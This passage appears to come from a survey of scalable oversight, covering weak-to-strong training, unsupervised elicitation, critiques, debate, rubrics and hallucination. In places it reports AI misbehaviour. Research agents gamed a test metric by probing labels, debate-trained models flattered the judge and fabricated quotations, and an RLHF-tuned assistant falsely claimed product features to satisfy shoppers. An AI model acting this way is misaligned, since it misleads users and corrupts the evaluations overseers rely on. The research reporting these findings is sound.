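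Models that only imitated solutions transferred less well. A 34-billion-parameter model that imitated solutions to easy problems got 32.2% of test problems right, against 35.4% when it imitated solutions to problems of every difficulty. Sun and colleagues say reward models transferred better because checking a solution is easier than producing one. Their reward models could judge each step of a solution, and a hard maths problem often consists of more steps of a familiar kind. Practice at checking steps would help less with noticing that a legal memo leaves out an important case.

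Later evidence is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They used a formula from educational testing with the same shape as Bradley-Terry:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. The models improved most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones. Fine-tuning on a distant level sometimes made a model worse than it was before.

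Part of the conflict comes from what "easy" means. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, barely correlate with how hard questions are for models. Many of Hase and colleagues' college questions may therefore have been no harder for the model than the school questions. Their result still matters for deciding what to show raters, because human difficulty determines which questions raters label correctly. But it gives much less reason to expect that training on easy questions will help with questions that are hard for both people and models. Chess may be an example. When Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles that are easy for people, the models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

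### Doing without outside labels

If the model already has the knowledge, developers might not need labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data with a method called internal coherence maximization. The method searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as the sum of the log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the most probable label under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It usually keeps changes that raise the score. The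 researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

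The advantage over crowdworkers was modest. One crowdworker labelled each reply pair in the training set, while the test used the majority vote of four people, so some of the gain may come from avoiding one person's random errors. The blog task is better evidence of knowledge beyond the raters'. People guessed the author's gender correctly only about 60% of the time, and using their labels as examples did not bring out the model's much greater ability. The misconceptions task is also encouraging, because the model mostly settled on the truth rather than the popular belief. But these misconceptions are famous, and plenty of text describes them as mistakes, whereas nobody has yet written such corrections for an error that all the experts still make.

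Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs that an untuned version of the model had labelled. The resulting assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, possibly because the human labels were especially good there. Another reward model did the scoring, and it could have failed to detect answers that exploited its flaws.

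The method can't discover a preference that the model has no reason to consider. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that contain the word "sun". When asked only which poem was better, the model did no better than chance. One preference label from that reader would have contained more information about their taste than the whole search. Wen and colleagues therefore expect people to keep writing the principles that models should follow, and to check how models interpret them.

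*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods can work. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, and preferring the most coherent set of answers keeps the model close to what it learnt in pretraining. That helps only if pretraining made the truth more prominent than the alternatives.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where correctness might not be the most salient feature. In one, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the researchers asked whether politicians' and commentators' statements were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted them by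 political leaning instead. The methods included a close relative of internal coherence maximization and a classifier trained on easy questions. All of them were also nearly as confident about contested political values as about maths.

Combining several methods only partly helped. The more serious problem is that developers would use unsupervised methods when they have no correct labels, so they might not notice that a method was identifying popular opinion or political loyalty instead of the truth. Human labels from a related topic could reveal some of these failures.

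### Automated research on weak supervision

AI agents have since made fast progress on the problem with small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, a 4-billion-parameter student and a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

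One of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's own prediction. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the combined label follows the strong model's prediction. A developer would want to do something similar with human raters, and the result suggests that the 10% that Burns and colleagues recovered on preferences was not a fixed limit.

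The 97% figure probably overstates how well the agents' methods would work elsewhere. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time, so the test data guided their search. In some cases they gamed the metric by changing one prediction at a time to see which label raised the score, or by running the programs in coding questions instead of learning from the supervisor. The best method also worked on maths and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4 with production preference data, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The untuned model's judgements about which reply was better were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting those judgements was too simple.

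*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a more modest gain. A 0.5-billion-parameter model learnt from 30% of the human preferences in four online forums, then labelled the rest to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. An automatic judge preferred the resulting models to their starting points 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for models trained on the human labels. A small model trained on many voters' preferences may smooth out their individual errors, but the comparison did not test whether it also corrects errors that most voters share.

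### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

All these methods depend on knowledge the model already has. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also create new abilities. The best evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, which removes rater error.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than the trained version. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered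 the share solved within 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's first-attempt accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. As a simplified example, suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a 5% chance per attempt. It solves about four on the first attempt and nearly all 80 within 256. Training then raises the chance to 60% on 70 of these problems and lowers it to zero on the other ten. The model now solves about 42 on the first attempt, but never more than 70, however many attempts it makes.

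Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest school maths problems that the original model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same for code, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. The original model was also already fairly likely to generate the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a distilled model, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts.

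*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities when it uses a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the problems as training proceeds. This could help because a model that never solves a hard problem never gets a reward for it, but practice on easier problems may raise its chance enough for a first success. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might change their result. They tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so their findings don't set a limit for today's systems.

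The two sides may also disagree partly about what counts as new. If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, it completes the whole proof about once in a million attempts, so a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly not produce a correct proof. If training raises the model's accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes the proof 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, so this is elicitation in a strict sense, but anyone who needs the proof gains something they could not have got before.

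None of these experiments used human preferences, so they bear on preference training only by analogy. Preferences carry less information about correctness than a reliable automatic check does. If training with an accurate check mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more frequent, training on a rater's approval is unlikely to add more when the model and the algorithm are the same. Preference training can still add knowledge by other routes. In its first stage, the model may learn to imitate answers that experts wrote. DPO can also use pairs of answers from a stronger model, in which case it is partly distillation.

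Getting a model to give a correct answer more often is very useful in itself, because most users see only one answer. An automatic check can find the one correct solution among 100 attempts, but a rater who can't judge the subject may pick the most persuasive attempt instead. Training then makes the persuasive answer more frequent, unless the reward model has generalised correctly from questions the rater could judge, or the rater has help.

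## Helping raters judge what they could not judge alone

A rater who can't tell whether a legal memo is sound may still be able to check one complaint about it, such as the claim that a later court overruled a case it relies on. Researchers working on scalable oversight study how to supervise models on tasks that supervisors can't judge reliably alone, and they look for ways to replace a hard overall judgement with smaller ones like this.

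### Critiques written by models

The simplest aid is a list of possible faults that a language model writes and the rater accepts or rejects. This approach assumes that checking a complaint takes less skill than finding the fault, and that raters will reject false complaints.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques from a model help people find flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a longer text. Some labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and recorded what it was. Others then looked for flaws, either with up to eight model critiques or with none. They found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers of the flawed summaries considered 71% of the labellers' criticisms valid when the labellers had critiques and 73% when they didn't. Valid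 criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with the critiques. Together these figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

Most of the extra faults were minor, and many were omissions. The researchers also found signs that the model could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, so a critic's failure to report any faults is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

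Training a critic on human preferences raises the original problem again, because someone has to judge the critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) got around this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, where they trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and then rate critiques of the same programs, so the contractors knew whether a critique had found the bug they inserted.

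CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT, but more than the unassisted contractors.

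McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The gap probably overstates how much the critiques improved contractors' judgement, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers and some contractors may have accepted false complaints.

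In a more direct experiment, contractors compared two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They had twenty minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers had to generate many attempts to get a correct solution but showed only one critique of each solution, so a critic with more computing power might have done better.

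It also matters how much of the assistant's opinion raters see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters checked whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Sending only those sentences to raters and using the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

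The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Only showing raters search results and quotations from web pages, without a verdict, significantly raised accuracy overall. This evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI had reached the right verdict, and did not lower it when the AI had reached the wrong one. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted ones when it was wrong. With the evidence alone, the combined system of people and AI reached 91.3% accuracy.

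This benefit did not last. By a later round, the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers who test an aid on new raters may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Specialists seem to find AI critiques useful but incomplete. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave submitted papers an AI review as well as the usual human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the committee members who answered a survey thought the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, while 49.4% thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, and some of the concerns may have been wrong, but the survey results suggest that an AI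 critic can help even a reader who knows the subject.

### Debate between models

A rater may not be able to tell whether a critique is true. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge and rewarding the winner during training. They hoped telling the truth convincingly would be the best way to win, because an opponent can expose a lie.

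*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large code change, and its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model cites the documentation of a library that the function uses. The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

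Debate has worked best when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool checked that the quotations were real. For comparison, other judges questioned a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

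| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, language-model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard only one advocate. Preference-based fine-tuning also selects for whatever persuades the judge, and it normally shows the judge no opposing argument.

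A rater may lack information, or may have it but not understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared these two situations using weaker models as judges. Debate helped judges who could not see the source text, but judges who read the text themselves did better still. On questions about maths, science and logic, where judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped little or not at all compared with judges answering alone. Much of the benefit in the reading experiments may therefore have come from the debaters' quotations from the text.

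Later work helps explain when debate is useful even if nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7–16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Judges accepted wrong answers less often, which matters for training because each acceptance rewards a mistake. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single good critique provided most of the benefit. This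 explanation of when debate helps is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate could correct people's existing beliefs. The study used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, and judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, questioning a single advocate changed accuracy little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

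The low starting point makes the gain look larger than it is. Judges who gave up their misconceptions and guessed would have reached 50%, so 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing. Groups of human judges using weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

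### Training models by debate

All these studies tested debate with the models' parameters fixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model. A Gemini model wrote solutions to maths problems and also played a critic who argued that they were wrong. A weaker, frozen Gemini model judged each solution eight times. The writer's reward was r, the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for breaking the format or word limit. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in debate training.

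| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the automatic check. More usefully, accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas with the judge alone it fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. The model had learnt to insert comments that imitated the judge or critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. With the critic, developers depend less on early stopping, which is hard to time without correct answers.

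Most preference data use side-by-side comparisons, but showing the judge two solutions this way failed even faster than showing it one. The judge chose between them partly for reasons other than correctness.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will usually exploit the judge without such limits. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. When they weakened the judge further, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply largely restored accuracy, but the writer's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

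Bluffing may be easier to detect in maths than in a dispute about a treatment plan, because maths has definite answers. Debate also has little track record outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such methods in production.

### When nobody can find the flawed step

Debate may fail if a dishonest model can hide its error. For example, it might break a false argument into 200 claims, each plausible and hard to check. Its opponent may correctly reject the conclusion, perhaps after working it out another way, but be unable to identify which claim is wrong. The judge then sees a detailed argument and an opponent with no specific objection. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

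Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with different rules. One model, the prover, still breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument contains an error that neither model can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities to many of the claims, and it wins because the prover can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. They prove that an honest estimator can do this on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover.

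A drawback is that some true arguments also lose. Suppose an argument holds only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. No judge could reliably tell 99.9% from 99%, yet the conclusion depends on the difference. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only with a stable argument, in which small changes in the claims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. A programmer can make an argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one matters less.

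This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and it assumes that people judge the final, simple claims correctly. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and others showing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Breaking a question into smaller ones therefore doesn't help if raters share a misconception about a smaller question that decides the answer.

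### Writing expertise down as criteria

Critiques and debate help raters as they judge. A rubric lets an expert do much of the work beforehand by writing a list of criteria, which a language model can then apply to thousands of answers that the expert never reads.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the list into a reward with a weighted average:

r(x, y) = ( w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ ) / ( w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ )

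Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. Each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights were 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

Suppose a rubric for a question about medication has two essential criteria (the right dose and a warning about allergies), one important criterion (when to seek help) and one optional criterion (plain language). An answer that meets all of them except the dose scores 2 out of 3, or 0.67. A pharmacist would reject that answer outright, but a weighted average lets other merits offset any fault unless the rubric includes a rule that certain failures reduce the score to zero.

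Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, each with 7 to 20 grading criteria. Their best method beat training on a judge's overall 1-to-10 score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains. Because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, it favours a model trained on them. GPQA-Diamond doesn't use rubrics, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the model learned something more general.

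Language models wrote most of the rubrics, but they relied on the expertise in reference answers from experts or stronger models. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them and 34.8% for rubrics written by people. A fixed list of general criteria, such as correctness and concision, worked poorly because it missed what mattered for each question.

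*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists write grading criteria at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-made training data. The specialist reads several answers, restates what the user wants, and writes criteria to match. This avoids rewarding an overly literal reading. For example, someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article doesn't need a list of beginners' vocabulary. The specialist then grades an answer by hand and checks that the AI judge agrees. Finally, they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's does too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to "his heart", so the specialist had to specify that alliteration means repeating the first stressed consonant sound.

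Training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of these prompts raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. The model's scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two instruction-following tests designed by other groups. Each figure comes from a single training run, and most of the prompts involve business writing, scheduling and similar tasks. The study is stronger evidence that rubrics teach a model to track many requirements than that they teach it specialist knowledge.

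Even strong models fail most of the tasks if they have to meet every criterion. In June 2026, the best model on the public ComplexConstraints test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4%. In CoreCraft, a simulated company where models act as agents, the best result Mehta and colleagues list was 30.8%. This standard is severe because a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time will meet 20 independent criteria only 36% of the time.

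Mehta and colleagues also cite a study that found a gap of about 27 percentage points in accuracy between judges using human-written and model-written rubrics. That seems to conflict with the HealthBench result, where training with either kind of rubric produced similar models. The difference may arise because the models writing rubrics in the HealthBench case had good reference answers to work from.

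Rubrics are likely to leave out judgement that depends on the whole answer. Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to make sense in isolation, so that a judge can apply it without specialist knowledge. This makes scoring more reliable, but a doctor may still object that a reply gives a rare side effect as much space as a common one, or answers every question except the one worrying the patient. An expert can write a criterion for such a fault after seeing it, but may not think of it in advance. Earlier sections described experts whose stated criteria did not account for their own scores, and a model that met its rubrics better while its answers got worse overall. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for one overall score. This may preserve some of the wider judgement, although the AI judge makes it instead of the expert.

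### What an automatic check can settle

A verifiable reward can be seen as a rubric with one criterion and a program to check it. Rater expertise limits training much less in maths and code because such programs stay just as reliable when the problems get harder. In Lean, for example, a programming language for writing proofs, each step must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program confirms that it does. In the notation used earlier, rater competence c on the question "Is this proof valid?" is practically 1, however long the proof is.

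Results from 2026 show how far formal proof checking reaches beyond what raters could judge. In October, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is extremely hard. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, also with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question from the late 1970s about whether one kind of algebraic formula is much harder to compute than another. Even a specialist comparing two attempted proofs might have preferred a familiar method that failed to an unfamiliar one that worked, but Lean can check both whether or not the method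 is new.

Weaker checks can miss more errors. Comparing a final answer with the known solution can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Tests of a program cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside one folder. The function checked whether the file's location began with the folder's name, so files in a different folder whose name began the same way would also pass. Ordinary tests could easily miss this flaw, but CriticGPT identified it.

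Lean can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real aim, which is understanding. Someone must also check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

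A valid proof can still be a poor explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reported that the proof was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. Preference data could help in such cases, because once Lean has rejected every invalid proof, mathematicians can choose the clearest of the rest without risk of rewarding a false one.

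### Which aid suits which question

A single piece of work, such as the legal memo on whether a former employee may join a competitor, can raise questions that need different kinds of help.

| Kind of question | Example | Most useful aid |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Do the cited cases exist? | An automatic search of a legal database |
| Decomposable | Do the cases support the argument? | Critiques, debate or a rubric |
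| Slow to reveal the truth | Will a court agree? | Evidence from similar cases, then the eventual ruling |
| Lacking an agreed standard | Is the risk worth taking? | A rubric that records the client's priorities |

Critiques and debate suit questions that can be broken into pieces the rater can judge. A critic can quote the paragraph where a judge limited an earlier ruling, and a rater without legal training may be able to see that the memo ignored it. A rubric suits points that come up in many memos, such as whether the employee signed a non-compete clause. The critic needs access to the law as well as the memo to notice that the memo omits an important case.

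None of these aids can show raters whether a prediction is correct before the outcome is known. Debate can bring out reasons to expect one court ruling over another, but the rater may still choose the wrong prediction because it was argued better. Developers can train on old cases with known outcomes if the model has not already read about them, though this works less well if the law has since changed. If the reward depends on a new ruling, it may arrive years after the model has gone out of use.

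Whether the client should take the risk depends partly on how much they value the job and how large a loss they could bear. A critic can point out a drawback the memo overlooked, but if two sensible people would choose differently, a debate has no correct answer to reach. A rubric makes the choice explicit and lets a judge apply it consistently, but someone must first decide whose priorities it should contain. The client can decide for this memo, but the developer of a chatbot that advises millions of people has to choose a standard, leave the choice to each user, or delegate it to a panel.

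## Claims that the preference data never covered

Critiques, debate and rubrics help only with questions that developers put to raters. Contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, but users ask a popular chatbot far more questions than that every hour. Some of those questions are about things neither the raters nor the model could know. Four cases each call for a different reply.

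| Case | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the model doesn't know | A little-known researcher's birthday | An admission of ignorance |
| An event after the training data | A user tells a model trained on text up to mid-2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis has fallen | A warning that the model's information may be out of date, then a search |
| A fringe claim presented as established | A formula derives the strength of electromagnetism from the golden ratio | An explanation that physicists don't accept the formula |
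| A false premise | A request to write up the discovery of a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun | A correction, because neutron stars can't be that heavy |

"I don't know" is the right answer only to the question about the birthday. The pretraining data probably contained enough physics to answer the question about the neutron star, so the model's answer there depends on whether fine-tuning leads it to use that physics.

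A model without a search engine would have trouble telling the fallen hypothesis from the golden-ratio formula, because each contradicts most of what experts had written by mid-2026. If it contradicted users more often, its reply about the formula would improve but its reply about the hypothesis would get worse. Agreeing more often would have the opposite effect. Rater expertise doesn't solve this, because an expert who judged answers in June 2026 would have been just as surprised in October.

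### The baseline

If the reward model gives every answer to a prompt the same reward, ideal tuning on the training objective would leave the model's answer probabilities for that prompt unchanged. The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp( r(x, y) / β ) and divides it by Z(x). When all the rewards are the same, these two numbers are equal and cancel, so π* = π_ref.

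Those answers may already be bad. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining trains it to do.

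Rewards are also rarely equal across all answers. A reward model might score all 365 possible birthdays the same and an admission of ignorance lower. The formula then preserves the relative probabilities of the dates but makes guessing more likely relative to admitting ignorance. Suppose the scores imply that raters would prefer a specific date to "I don't know" 65% of the time. The date's reward is then higher by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, and at β = 0.1 tuning multiplies the odds of guessing by about 490. A model that admitted ignorance 90% of the time before tuning would do so less than 2% of the time afterwards.

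A reward model can prefer a specific answer to "I'm not sure" on a question about a birthday even if no rater ever judged such a question, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Raters may have compared thousands of answers about cooking and programming, where the model usually knew the answer and a full reply deserved to win. Training on those comparisons can teach the reward model to score specific answers higher in general. The policy also shares its parameters across prompts, so habits that earn rewards on familiar questions, such as confidence, helpfulness and agreement, can spread to questions where they do harm.

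### How models learn to guess

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how this happens using Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model to imitate different answers.

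The researchers trained one version on the correct answer to every question, and it increasingly gave wrong answers when new questions were unfamiliar. They trained another on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and correct answers for the rest, and it increasingly admitted ignorance when new questions were unfamiliar. They trained the last version on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and it admitted ignorance about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

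Kang and colleagues explain that a model can't learn the right answer to each question it knows nothing about, but it can learn what kind of answer to give. If the training answers are always specific, it learns to give specific answers to these questions too. The experiment with random labels shows that the number of admissions of ignorance in the data matters less than which questions they are paired with. A developer therefore has to find out what the particular model doesn't know, which may differ from what raters find difficult.

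Reinforcement learning had the same effect. In one run, a correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention cost 3. In another, abstaining cost nothing. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected reward for answering is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

If abstaining loses 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, the model does better by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. If abstaining loses nothing, answering is better only when that chance is above 0.6. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions under the first reward and to abstain under the second.

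Reward models also have to score claims whose accuracy they can't assess. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models, both with labels from an automatic fact-checker, to score the facts in biographies and in summaries of books and films. GPT-3.5 wrote the training answers for the standard reward model. Those answers included correct claims that were unfamiliar to Llama 2, the model from which the reward model was built, so it learnt to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Llama 2 wrote the answers for the "conservative" reward model. Its unfamiliar claims were mostly wrong, so that reward model learnt to give such claims low scores.

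| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Policies trained with the two reward models produced about the same number of true claims, but the conservative model led to far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from saying less.

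This result is a problem for developers who hire experts, because an expert who correctly approves an obscure claim may teach the reward model to approve obscure claims in general, including invented ones it can't distinguish from true ones. In this experiment, a fact-checker with access to reference material supplied the labels, yet the standard reward model still overrated unfamiliar answers. More competent raters would help most if they judged answers written by the model being trained, because unfamiliar claims in those answers are often false.

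### When approval comes before the facts

Kang and colleagues rewarded accuracy, whereas Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models trained for user satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In their main experiment, an assistant helped a shopper find a product with a particular feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. The shopper could see only the price.

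| What Llama-3-8b did | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the feature when its information left this out | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Claimed the feature when the product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
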